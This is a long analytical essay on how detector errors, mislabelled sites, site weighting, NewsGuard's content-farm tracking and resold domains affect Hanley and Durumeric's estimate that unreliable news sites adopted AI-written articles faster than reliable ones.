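Hanley and Durumeric trained another classifier to sort the articles into eight topics, and it had an F1 score of 0.819 in a test. They then used odds ratios to compare the topics of flagged and unflagged articles within each group of sites. An odds ratio above 1 means that a topic was more common among flagged articles. For example, if health made up 5 percent of the unflagged articles on unreliable sites, an odds ratio of 2.06 would mean that it made up nearly 10 percent of the flagged ones.

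| Topic | Unreliable sites | Reliable sites |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.06 | 0.89 |
| Science | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| World | 1.56 | 0.80 |
| National news | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| Entertainment | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Business | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| Sports | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Technology | 0.21 | 0.66 |

Business was the most common topic among flagged articles on reliable sites, which fits the history of automated market reports. The flagged articles on unreliable sites covered varied topics, including COVID-19 vaccines, Ed Sheeran's love life, and the tensions between Russia and Ukraine.

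The health result is the most worrying, but Hanley and Durumeric did not check whether the flagged health articles were false. Some of the pattern could also come from the detector, if it is more likely to flag the impersonal style common in science and health writing.

### The jump after ChatGPT's release

Hanley and Durumeric used an interrupted time series to test whether ChatGPT's release coincided with a change. The method uses the trend before an event to estimate what would have happened without it, then measures how far the later data depart from that estimate. In its simplest form, the model is

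share on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*

where *T* is the day of the release and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The starting level is *a* and the earlier trend is *b*. The immediate jump is *c*, and *d* is the change in the trend. If the earlier trend pointed to a share of 0.8 percent just after the release and the actual share was 1.3 percent, the jump would be 0.5 percentage points. The researchers used a version called ARIMA, which also allows for the fact that the share on one day tends to resemble the share on the days before.

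They estimated a jump of 0.50 percentage points on unreliable sites and 0.04 on reliable ones. Only the jump on unreliable sites was statistically significant. The least popular sites had the largest jumps, 1.68 points for unreliable sites and 0.79 for reliable ones, and both were significant. Among unreliable sites, the trend also steepened by 0.006. If that figure is per day, it would have added about 0.9 points by May 1, nearly twice the initial jump.

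The researchers say that this analysis does not prove causation. Anything else that changed on unreliable sites around the end of November 2022 would also show up as a jump. The nearly flat result for reliable sites makes some explanations less likely, such as a general change in the news that fooled the detector, because such a change would probably have affected both groups.

A few sites could also produce a jump of this size. If ten of the 1,059 unreliable sites had gone from no AI-written articles to half of their output, the average would have risen by 0.47 percentage points. In early 2023, the share of AI-written articles on unreliable sites climbed and then dipped. Hanley and Durumeric trace this mainly to a few sites, including foreignpolicyi.org and prophecynewswatch.com, which greatly increased their output of flagged articles and then cut it. They also note that Google searches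 for ChatGPT fell over the same weeks, from 87 to 75 percent of their peak.

### Chatbot phrases left in articles

Hanley and Durumeric also looked for evidence that did not depend on their detector. When ChatGPT declines a request, it often uses a stock phrase, which a careless publisher may leave in the article. They searched all 15.46 million articles for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "I cannot complete this prompt", from a list that NewsGuard had used to find AI-generated sites. They found 570 articles with such phrases on 280 sites. The number rose from almost none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023.

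Forbes.com had the most, with 32, followed by dailymail.co.uk with 29, fairobserver.com with 19, and theregister.com and patheos.com with 13 each. The Register covers technology, and Forbes and the Daily Mail were among the many outlets reporting on ChatGPT in those months. A journalist who quotes ChatGPT's refusal to answer a question produces a human-written article that contains the phrase. Such articles would also have become more common as public interest grew, so the rising number could reflect either quotation or careless publishing.

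The paper does not report how many of the 570 articles merely quoted ChatGPT. Reading them all would have taken a few days at most, and a random sample of 100 would have given a useful estimate. Such articles could plausibly make up a large share of the 570, especially on the sites at the top of the list. The researchers also do not report how many of the 570 their detector had flagged, which would have helped separate articles that merely quoted ChatGPT from AI-written ones.

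Even if all these articles were AI-written, the check would support only the timing of the increase. Six articles a day is about 180 a month, while the detector flagged more than 25,000 in the last month of the study. The check also does not test the paper's main finding, which compares growth on reliable and unreliable sites.

### Links on Reddit

In an appendix to the preprint, Hanley and Durumeric examined whether people shared the flagged articles on Reddit. They searched an archive of Reddit posts up to March 31, 2023, and found links to 254,302 articles from the sites they studied. The detector had flagged 3,428 of the 235,003 articles from reliable sites (1.5 percent) and 209 of the 19,299 from unreliable sites (1.1 percent).

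Among posts linking to reliable sites, the share with a flagged article rose only from 1.26 to 1.43 percent between January 2022 and March 2023. For unreliable sites, the appendix reports a 6.39 percent relative increase, but the shares it gives fall by a third, from 2.50 percent in February 2022 to 1.67 percent in March 2023, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The counts are tiny in any case, at about one flagged article every two days.

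Flagged articles drew fewer comments than others from the same site, by an average of 5.8 for reliable sites and 5.6 for unreliable ones. Readers may have found them duller, but the topics may also explain the gap. Investopedia, Reuters and CNBC supplied the most flagged links among reliable sites, and stock market updates probably attract little discussion whoever writes them.

The appendix also names the unreliable sites with the most flagged links. The Daily Mail had 96, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had 34. The Washington Examiner and Britain's Daily Express are also on the list. The results for unreliable sites on Reddit therefore depend largely on the Daily Mail, a widely read British tabloid that most people would not think of as a misinformation site.

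### What the count leaves out

Hanley and Durumeric studied only English-language articles, and they warn that the results largely do not apply to other languages. They also excluded articles shorter than 1,000 characters, or about 140 words, because detectors are unreliable on short texts. The length cutoff probably affects reliable sites more, since news agencies automate sports results, earthquake reports and market updates, which are often short.

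The list of sites was fixed, so adding new sites to the data can't explain a rise in AI-written articles. But the list leaves out sites launched after ChatGPT's release, and Hanley and Durumeric think it likely that new misinformation sites appeared in those months. The study measures how existing publishers changed and would miss new sites created with ChatGPT.

The study's definition of AI-written articles excludes AI text that a person heavily edited, and the study did not try to detect such text. A newsroom whose reporters heavily rework chatbot drafts every day could therefore have a measured share of AI-written articles near zero, while a site that publishes such drafts unchanged would have a high share. If reliable sites edit AI drafts more than unreliable sites do, part of the measured gap between them reflects the difference in editing.

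For these reasons, and because of the strict threshold, the researchers call their percentages rough and probably too low. They trained the detector for news articles from this period and expected detection to become harder as models improved. They also say the detector is meant for measuring trends, not for deciding whether a particular article is AI-written.

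## How label and detector errors change the measured gap

Hanley and Durumeric reported that the average share of articles flagged as AI-written rose by 474 percent on unreliable sites and by 57.3 percent on reliable ones. This suggests that the share of AI-written articles grew about eight times as fast on unreliable sites. That ratio depends on how growth is measured, how often the detector and the site labels are wrong, and how large and small sites are averaged. The corrected figures below are new calculations from the paper's published numbers, and each holds only under the assumptions stated with it.

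### Relative and absolute change

The average share rose by 1.85 percentage points on unreliable sites, from 0.39 percent, and by 0.51 points on reliable sites, from 0.88 percent. The first rise was 3.6 times the second in percentage points but eight times the second in relative terms, because reliable sites started with a share 2.3 times as high.

When the starting share is low, a small change in it greatly alters the relative rise. If the January 2022 share on unreliable sites had been 0.59 percent, two more articles in every thousand, the same rise of 1.85 points would have been a 314 percent increase instead of 474 percent.

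### Correcting for detector errors

Let *p* be the true share of AI-written articles, *s* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The detector flags a share *s* of the AI-written articles and a share *f* of the human-written ones, so the measured share *m* is

*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and the true share is

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains this correction, which medical researchers use for imperfect tests. For example, if a detector with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 1.79 percent of articles, the true share is (1.79 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 1 percent.

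This correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They suggest correcting an estimate once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. The false positive rate in Hanley and Durumeric's main tests, 0.7 percent, is almost a third of even their highest group average, 2.22 percent.

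But the published error rates don't fit the early data. With a false positive rate of 1 percent and a recall of 97.2 percent, the formula gives negative true shares for January 2022: −0.6 percent for unreliable sites and −0.1 percent for reliable ones. The real false positive rate must have averaged no more than 0.39 percent on unreliable sites and 0.88 percent on reliable ones. It may have been lower than in the test because the detector's human-written training articles came mostly from the sites in the study, while the test articles came from a separate collection.

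The false positive rate may also have differed between the two groups. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set their detector's threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate on test data. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) found a similar problem in computer science papers from before ChatGPT. One of their two methods classed 13.1 percent of review papers as AI-generated, compared with 1.9 percent of other papers. Without a correction for each group, they would have measured an 11-point gap in AI use at a time when there was little AI-written text.

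Differences in writing style could cause this. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reviews evidence that detectors wrongly flag text by non-native English writers more often, because their vocabulary and syntax tend to be simpler. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that a formal register and a rigid template may also make human writing look machine-made. Either could affect news sites. Hanley and Durumeric's detector flagged 15 percent of the articles on Egypt Today, an English-language Egyptian site, in January 2022 and 21 percent in April 2023. If the January 2022 detections were all due to style, only about 6 percentage points of the later share would be new AI use.

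A detector that is right on average can still distort a comparison between two groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which the errors have opposite signs in two equal groups and average zero overall. If a detector overstates the share by 0.25 points in one group and understates it by 0.25 points in the other, the measured gap is off by half a point.

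### What the January detections could mean

Some of the January 2022 detections may have been correct. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) found that some flagged items from broadcasters looked like machine-made templates, such as weather forecasts. Hanley and Durumeric's definition also counts these as synthetic.

At one extreme, all the January detections were false, so the false positive rate in each group equals its January share. If these rates stayed the same until May 2023, the true shares in May were about 1.9 percent on unreliable sites and 0.5 percent on reliable ones at a recall of 97.2 percent, or 2.9 and 0.8 percent at the 63.9 percent recall from the ChatGPT rewriting test. At the other extreme, all the January detections were correct and the false positive rate was zero. The table also includes the two mixed cases and assumes the same recall in both groups.

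| January detections on unreliable sites | January detections on reliable sites | True shares in May at 97.2% recall | Gap in points | Gap at 63.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | All correct | 2.3% and 1.4% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| All false | All false | 1.9% and 0.5% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| All false | All correct | 1.9% and 1.4% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All correct | All false | 2.3% and 0.5% | 1.8 | 2.7 |

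The measured gap in May was 0.83 points. The third row gives the smallest corrected gap, and a gap close to that is plausible because large news organisations were already automating market reports. Even in that row, unreliable sites had the larger share.

### Why a constant false positive rate cancels out

If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the measured change between two dates is

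*m*₂ − *m*₁ = (*s* − *f*) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

When the change is measured in percentage points, the false positives at the two dates almost cancel, and the small *f* that remains has little effect. False positives still distort a relative change, because they are included in the starting share, which is the denominator. In this invented example, the true share rises from 0.2 to 1.2 percent in both groups, and the detector catches 80 percent of AI-written articles.

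| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Measured share at the start | 0.36% | 0.86% |
| Measured share at the end | 1.16% | 1.65% |
| Absolute rise | 0.80 points | 0.79 points |
| Relative rise | 222% | 92% |

Both groups grew by the same amount, but the relative rise looks more than twice as large in Group A. The starting shares are close to the real shares, 0.39 and 0.88 percent, so different false positive rates could explain much of the difference between the 474 and 57.3 percent rises.

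False positives could not easily account for the difference in absolute rises, about 1.3 points. The false positive rate, which started at 0.39 percent at most, would have had to increase by 1.3 points more on unreliable sites than on reliable ones. Different recall is also an unlikely explanation, because the true rises would be equal only if recall on reliable sites were less than a third of that on unreliable sites, such as 28 percent compared with 97. It is therefore much safer to conclude that the share rose more on unreliable sites than that it rose eight times as fast.

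### Label errors unrelated to AI use

Some of the sites on each list may have the wrong label. Let *a* be the share of sites labelled unreliable that really are unreliable, and *b* the share of sites labelled reliable that really are reliable. If *U* and *R* are the true average AI shares of unreliable and reliable sites, the measured averages are

labelled unreliable = *a* × *U* + (1 − *a*) × *R*

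labelled reliable = *b* × *R* + (1 − *b*) × *U*

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*U* − *R*)

This assumes that wrongly labelled sites use AI as much, on average, as correctly labelled sites of the same true kind. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, about 210 labels on the unreliable list and 200 on the reliable one are wrong, and the measured gap is 70 percent of the true one. A measured gap of 0.83 points would then imply a true gap of 1.19, with true shares of 2.46 and 1.27 percent. The gaps in the earlier table run from 0.5 to 2.7 points, and the same correction would raise them to between 0.7 and 3.8.

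The values of 0.8 and 0.9 are only illustrations. Park and colleagues checked articles, so their results do not show how many sites have the wrong label. Researchers also cannot safely borrow the values from another study, because they depend on the mix of sites. Suppose a rater correctly lists 80 percent of unreliable sites as unreliable and wrongly lists 5 percent of reliable ones. If the rater checks 1,000 unreliable and 2,000 reliable sites, 89 percent of the listed sites are unreliable. With only 100 unreliable sites and the same 2,000 reliable ones, the share falls to 44 percent.

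In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) derives the same factor for groups labelled by a language model and traces it to a 1973 paper by Aigner. More data doesn't remove the error. Farahat resampled 35,618 job postings 200 times to estimate the pay gap between remote and other jobs, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval missed the true value every time. Likewise, having 15 million articles makes the average for each list more precise but doesn't correct any site's label.

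### Label errors related to AI use

If wrongly labelled sites use AI unusually often, the simple factor no longer applies. In the next example, each list has 100 sites. The unreliable list wrongly includes 20 reliable sites, and the reliable list wrongly includes 10 unreliable ones. The AI share is 2 percent for correctly labelled unreliable sites and 1 percent for correctly labelled reliable sites. Only the AI use of the 30 wrongly labelled sites varies.

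| AI share of the 20 reliable sites on the unreliable list | AI share of the 10 unreliable sites on the reliable list | Measured gap in points | True gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 6% | 2% | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 14% | −0.5 | 2.3 |

In the first row, the errors are unrelated to AI use, and the gap shrinks to 70 percent of its true size, as the formula predicts. In the second, a few reliable sites wrongly labelled unreliable use AI heavily and create almost the whole gap. In the last two, a rater has mistaken polished AI-written sites for reliable ones, which hides the gap in one row and reverses it in the next. Every row has the same number of wrong labels, so *a* and *b* alone cannot distinguish these cases.

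Farahat found errors of this kind in real data. The language model missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and the jobs it missed paid about 8 percent more than the ones it caught. This was partly because it tended to miss brief mentions of remote work in long postings for better-paid jobs. The measured pay gap was nearly 40 percent too small. The usual check looks only at the postings the model classed as remote, so it would not have revealed the problem.

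TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, describe a program called Perspective that was 92 percent accurate at recognising toxic online comments but too often classed comments as toxic if they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. According to its labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but human labels showed no such relationship. In one of their simulations, errors related to the outcome reversed the sign of the result. Of the 48 published studies they reviewed, only one corrected for such errors.

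Comparing how much two groups change over time does not solve the problem. Denteh and Kédagni (2022) show in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* that classification errors unrelated to the outcome generally make the estimated difference too small, while errors related to it can give the estimate the wrong sign. Hanley and Durumeric's main finding is a comparison of this type. Their lists mostly predate the spread of ChatGPT, so a site's later AI use is less likely to have affected its label, but mislabeled sites could still have been quicker to adopt AI.

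### Site size and weighting

The ratio of 3.6 between the absolute rises is an average over sites of very different popularity.

| Popularity rank | Rise on unreliable sites divided by rise on reliable sites | Difference between the rises in points |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 6.8 | 1.51 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 6.0 | 1.15 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 11.1 | 1.41 |
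| Below 10 million | 1.6 | 1.29 |

The ratio varies from 1.6 to 11.1, mainly because the rises on reliable sites are small in the middle rows. The difference in points is a better summary because it is steadier, between 1.15 and 1.51 in every group except the most popular sites. However, the top and bottom rows are based on few sites. Only 11 of the most popular sites are labelled unreliable, so a rise of 8 points on one of them could produce that group's whole average rise. Among the 88 least popular reliable sites, the whole average rise could come from four sites where AI-written articles went from none to half of the output. Moving those four to the unreliable list would then remove the rise on reliable sites in that group.

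The averages also count every site equally. Suppose one site publishes 900 articles, of which 1 percent are AI-written, and another publishes 100, of which 20 percent are. The average per site is 10.5 percent, but only 2.9 percent of all the articles are AI-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of average. The detector flagged AI use in 1.7 percent of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent of articles in smaller papers. When each newspaper counts equally, the averages are 5.0 and 8.5 percent. The ratio of the smaller papers' rate to the larger papers' rate is therefore more than five when articles are weighted equally and less than two when newspapers are.

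Hanley and Durumeric give the share per article only for all sites together, at 1.78 percent by the end of the study. Unreliable sites published 22 percent of all articles over the whole period. If they still published 22 percent at the end, and 2.22 percent of their articles were flagged, the share on reliable sites was about 1.7 percent and the gap 0.6 points. Reliable sites would then have published nearly three quarters of the flagged articles. But the published totals would also fit no gap, if larger unreliable sites used less AI and the group's share per article was 1.78 percent.

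Researchers can average per site to study how publishers behave, or per article to study what publishers produce. To estimate what people read, researchers would need to weight articles by views, as Dobi and colleagues do. Dobi and colleagues also recommend measuring the error rates on a sample weighted the same way, because a detector may make more mistakes on popular items.

### Checks that a study can run

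The false positive rate for each group is probably the easiest thing to check, because researchers can run the detector on articles that the same sites published before language models were widely available. Hanley and Durumeric had several million articles from 2018, mostly not used for training, so they could have measured the rate for both groups. The sample has to be large because the rates are low. At a rate of 0.4 percent, 1,000 articles would yield about four false positives, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 1 percent. With 10,000 articles, the range narrows to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The articles should also come from many sites, since Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster on particular ones.

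A correction can be of little use if the error rates behind it come from a small sample. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV rate among pregnant women from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, but the corrected rate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because they estimated the test's false positive rate from only 32 people without HIV.

A second detector can help show whether early detections were real. Visokay and colleagues ran a more accurate commercial detector on a sample of pages from before 2022. Their main detector had flagged 1,593 of these pages, and the commercial one flagged none of them. Hanley and Durumeric's January 2022 detections could be tested the same way, although template-written articles might still need a human reader.

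The simplest check for label errors is to repeat the analysis with several lists. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels to estimate the correct result without any hand-checked data. The basic method requires the labels' errors to be independent of one another, which is unlikely for lists copied from the same sources. For a similar reason, Visokay and colleagues left one detector out of their model because it tended to miss the same texts as another from the same company. Denteh and Kédagni use several data sources to calculate a range for the true effect. Their method allows for errors related to the outcome but still requires the sources to have different error rates.

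Where numeric scores are available, researchers can also compare AI use across the whole scale. Denteh and Kédagni point out that splitting an imprecise score at a threshold inevitably misclassifies some cases. Using the full scale avoids this but does not remove the rater's mistakes.

The most informative check is to review a sample of sites from each list by hand. If reviewers checked 150 sites from each and confirmed 120 of the unreliable labels and 135 of the reliable ones, *a* + *b* − 1 would be 0.70, give or take 0.08. The corrected gap would be between about 1.1 and 1.3 points, before allowing for chance variation in the measured gap. Comparing AI use on correctly and wrongly labelled sites would also show whether label errors are related to AI use.

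A simple random sample would be inefficient for that comparison, because only 179 of the 1,059 unreliable sites had any flagged articles near the end of the study. Reviewers could check all 179 and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent the full list. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction that combines machine labels with human labels from such a sample. The correction requires that every item had a known chance of selection.

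Reviewers should not see how much AI-written text the detector found on a site. In Farahat's study, the relationship between salary and a reader's judgements about remote work was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary, though the difference was not conclusive. Human labels can also be wrong, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) warns that corrections of this kind are sensitive to such mistakes. Farahat first treated employers' records of which jobs were remote as correct, but in 86 percent of the model's apparent false positives, the text of the posting showed that the job was remote. Reviewers of news sites would first have to agree on whether "unreliable" means publishing false stories or ignoring journalistic norms, because the same label could be an error under only one of these definitions.

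## Sites labelled unreliable because AI writes them

Raters sometimes label a site unreliable because it publishes AI-written articles without telling its readers. A researcher who then compares reliable and unreliable sites will find more AI text on the unreliable ones, partly because raters gave some of them that label for their heavy use of AI. NewsGuard tracks AI content farms, which publish large amounts of AI-written text with little human oversight and present it as ordinary news. Its list grew from 49 sites in May 2023 to 3,006 in March 2026.

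### How NewsGuard finds AI content farms

*Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) describes how NewsGuard's analysts found the first 49 sites by searching Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring service for phrases that chatbots often produce, such as "my cutoff date in September 2021". They then looked for more such phrases on each site and ran some of its articles through GPTZero, a detector. On CelebritiesDeaths.com they found an article that announced Joe Biden's death and continued with a chatbot's apology for being unable to write misleading content.

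All 49 sites had at least one article with a leftover error message, but the search would have missed content farms whose owners were careful enough to delete such messages. NewsGuard wrote to the 29 sites that listed contact details. Two admitted using AI, two avoided the questions, 17 did not reply and eight had given invalid addresses. ScoopEarth.com, a celebrity site whose Facebook page had 124,000 followers, later insisted that people wrote all its articles.

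Most of the 49 sites did not spread misinformation, according to Sadeghi and Arvanitis. BestBudgetUSA.com, for example, mainly summarised or rewrote articles from CNN. Such a site doesn't meet journalistic norms, because nobody checks its articles and readers don't know who or what wrote them. Many of its articles may still be as accurate as the originals.

NewsGuard (2026) announced in March that it now uses software from Pangram Labs, an AI-detection company, to look for news sites with a substantial portion of AI-written content, and that analysts review the results to remove false positives. In the announcement, NewsGuard didn't specify how large a portion counts as substantial.

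The criteria seem to have changed too. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, say that every site on the tracker meets four:

- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that people wrote it.
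- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

The March announcement lists only three criteria, omitting human oversight. A small newspaper whose editor checks and corrects every AI draft but never tells readers about the AI could qualify as a content farm under these three criteria, but not under the original four. An error message in a published article is evidence both that AI wrote the text and that nobody read it before publication. A detector's score is evidence only that AI wrote the text, so analysts now need another way to judge oversight. If they don't judge it, the newer entries on the tracker may include sites that the original method would have excluded.

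### What the count can show

NewsGuard reported 125 sites soon after the first report, and The Decoder later reported nearly 1,000 in 16 languages. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2023) quotes a Washington Post article that put the number above 600 in December 2023. In March 2026 NewsGuard said that the tracker's total had more than doubled in a year to 3,006, which implies fewer than 1,503 sites in March 2025.

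| Date | Sites found | Average added per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 49 | |
| December 2023 | more than 600 | about 70 |
| March 2025 | fewer than 1,503 | about 60 at most |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | at least 125 |

In March 2026, NewsGuard put the pace at 300 to 500 new sites a month, several times the average for most of the tracker's history. It interprets this as accelerating growth in AI text. Some of the increase is probably real, because language models have become cheaper and better. But the table also suggests that additions slowed, or at least did not speed up, between December 2023 and March 2025. This is more likely because newer chatbots left fewer error messages for analysts to find than because people lost interest in launching AI content farms. If so, the switch to a detector would have uncovered many farms that had been running for some time.

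The date NewsGuard adds a site doesn't show when the site started publishing AI text. To separate growth in the number of these sites from better searching, NewsGuard could report when each site registered its domain and published its first flagged article. It could also run the new detector on archived pages from 2024 to count the farms the old method missed.

Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported in July that one investigator had identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's March total for 16 languages. The definitions may differ and the counts were four months apart, but a gap this large suggests that NewsGuard's figure is far below the true number.

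The count also gives every site equal weight. NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that builds imitation local newspapers. Counting operators instead of sites would reduce those 358, about 12 percent of the total, to one. The number of sites is also a weak guide to readership. One of the original 49, FilthyLucre.com, had Facebook, Instagram and Twitter pages with no followers.

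NewsGuard licenses the list to advertisers that want to avoid such sites, so it has a commercial reason to find more of them. It also has some reason to be careful, because listing genuine news sites by mistake would hurt its clients. The tracker is best read as a large collection of examples and a minimum count of AI content farms, and it is a poor measure of how fast they are spreading.

### When AI use determines the label

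AI content farms distort comparisons between reliable and unreliable sites. Suppose a researcher studies 100 news sites. Sixty are reliable, and AI writes 2 percent of their articles on average. Another 30 regularly publish false stories, and AI writes 4 percent of their articles. The last ten are AI content farms, where AI writes 80 percent of the articles. The rater has labelled the farms unreliable because they do not disclose their use of AI.

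| Where the researcher puts the ten farms | Average AI share, unreliable sites | Average AI share, reliable sites | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the unreliable sites | 23% | 2% | 21 |
| In neither group | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| With the reliable sites | 4% | 13% | −9 |

In the first row, the unreliable average is (30 × 4 + 10 × 80) / 40, or 23 percent. The researcher could report that unreliable sites use AI more than eleven times as much as reliable ones, but 19 of the 21 percentage points in that gap come from ten sites that the rater labelled unreliable because they use AI. The second row shows the part of the gap that does not result from the rater's rule.

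The third row could arise if the rater looked only for false stories and the farms mostly published accurate rewrites of other outlets' reporting. Reliable sites would then seem to use AI much more than unreliable ones. The 100 sites behave the same way in every row.

The rater may still be right about the farms. A site without editors has no process for catching errors, and Lazer and colleagues defined fake news partly by the lack of such a process. The first row also suits a researcher who wants to know how much AI text appears on the sites that a browser extension warns readers about. But it isn't evidence that publishers of false stories have been quicker to adopt AI, because only the second row is relevant to that question.

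A less obvious circularity arises when the researcher and the rater use the same detector. Suppose the detector mistakes a translator's stiff English for AI text and the rater's analysts miss the error. The rater labels the site unreliable because of the false positives, and the researcher then counts the same articles as AI-written. A second detector would catch some of these errors.

Reliability databases may omit some content farms. Sadeghi and Arvanitis explained in 2023 that NewsGuard scores such sites as they gain engagement, so a small farm could be on the tracker without a score. A study that uses the scores would then include the successful farms but miss the obscure ones.

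Researchers can reduce the problem by using labels that predate a site's use of AI. They can also report results with and without the sites whose rating mentions AI. If they switched to NewsGuard's criterion on false content, the label would no longer depend on whether a site discloses its use of AI, but AI content farms that publish accurate articles might then count as reliable, as in the third row. Putting AI content farms in a separate class avoids having to label them reliable or unreliable.

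### New sites missing from fixed lists

Hanley and Durumeric largely avoided this circularity in their study of 3,074 sites by using older lists, but those lists missed farms founded later. Many of the first 49 farms began publishing in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023). A list from 2022 could not have included TNewsNetwork.com, WaveFunction.info or HarmonyHustle.com, whose domains were registered in February, March and April 2023 respectively.

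A few missing sites could have had a large effect on the study's averages. Suppose the researchers had added NewsGuard's 49 farms to the 1,059 unreliable sites, whose final average was 2.22 percent, and the detector had flagged 90 percent of the farms' articles. The average would have risen to

(1,059 × 2.22 + 49 × 90) / 1,108 = 6.1 percent

This is nearly three times the published figure, though the number of sites rises by less than 5 percent. The actual effect of the 49 farms would have been smaller, because they published in seven languages and the study covered only English. But NewsGuard's search for error messages had probably missed many English-language farms.

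The number of articles is just as sensitive to a few new sites. The detector flagged 25,561 articles in the final month, or about 850 a day across all the sites. Some of the farms published hundreds of articles a day. If the detector flagged most of their articles, ten new sites that each published 100 AI-written articles a day would have more than doubled the total.

Adding the farms would have brought the circularity back, however, because NewsGuard found them by looking for AI text. To capture growth through new sites, which a frozen list misses, a researcher needs to find those sites by a rule unrelated to AI. For example, the researcher could list every news site that first appears in a search engine's news results in a given month, draw a random sample of several hundred, and have raters check their stories for falsehoods before anyone runs an AI detector. This would take much more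 work than downloading a list, but it would measure AI use among new sites without selecting them for it.

### Old domains with new owners

A fixed list can also become wrong when a site on it changes hands, because the label stays with the domain after the journalists have left. Buyers want old domains because they come with readers and a good position in search results. Hounsel and colleagues' program used a domain's age as one sign of an authentic news site, but old domains are easy to buy.

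The Frisky, an American women's entertainment site, shows how much can change behind the same address.

| Date | What happened at thefrisky.com |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The site launches |
| 2016 | Digital Remedy, an advertising company, acquires it |
| January 2017 | Media Bias/Fact Check first reviews it |
| June 2018 | Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian music producer, buys the domain |
| February 2021 | Media Bias/Fact Check updates its review and rates the site "questionable" |
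| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Hanley and Durumeric's detector flags 23.6 percent of its articles |

BuzzFeed News' *How A Popular Women's Website Became A Pay-To-Play Nightmare* describes the site in the first year after the sale. Vujinović had removed the original authors' names and republished much of their work under the byline "Wendy Stokes", with a photograph of an actress. Digital Remedy's director of legal affairs said the company still owned the rights to the archive. The site published about 20 articles a day, most of them rewritten from other websites, and Vujinović appeared to be selling space for guest posts at up to about $130 each. The site still drew more than a million page views a month.

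The Frisky was unreliable by most definitions years before ChatGPT. Van Zandt (2021), in *Daily Source Bias Check*, rated it questionable for its lack of transparency, poor sourcing and promotion of pseudoscience, and did not mention AI. If the site was on Hanley and Durumeric's list of unreliable sites, it is an example of a site that was already unreliable before it adopted AI.

It is unclear whether the study listed The Frisky as reliable or unreliable. The paper's table of the heaviest AI publishers gives each site's share and popularity but not its label, and the study's rules could support either one. Media Bias/Fact Check's *The Frisky* rates the site's politics left-center, which could qualify it as reliable. The same review classes it as a questionable source with low credibility. That could put it on the unreliable list through the Iffy Index, but only if the researchers used a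 version from October 2022 or later. The index's earlier rule would have excluded The Frisky because, like Breitbart, it had a factual grade of "mixed".

Whether The Frisky is labelled reliable or unreliable makes little difference to the study's main finding. The site ranked between 100,000 and 1 million in popularity, along with other sites in a group of 195 unreliable and 969 reliable ones. If its share of AI-written articles rose from zero to 23.6 percent, it added 0.12 percentage points to the unreliable sites' average or 0.02 to the reliable sites' average. Either figure is about a tenth of the rise in that average, and the unreliable sites' average would still have risen far more. But a tenth is a lot for one site to contribute, and a handful of similar cases could affect the finding.

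Such cases are common enough to worry about. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, Vujinović says he buys up to ten established websites a day, and the reporter Micah Loewinger explains that Vujinović looks for dead sites on auction services like GoDaddy. His purchases include The Hairpin, another well-known women's site, and a former official website of Pope Benedict XVI. Most of the domains he buys were probably never on a researcher's list of news sites. But if just ten of the 2,015 reliable sites in Hanley and Durumeric's study had changed hands and switched from publishing no AI-written articles to publishing only those, the average share of AI-written articles on reliable sites would have risen by 0.50 percentage points, close to the measured rise of 0.51.

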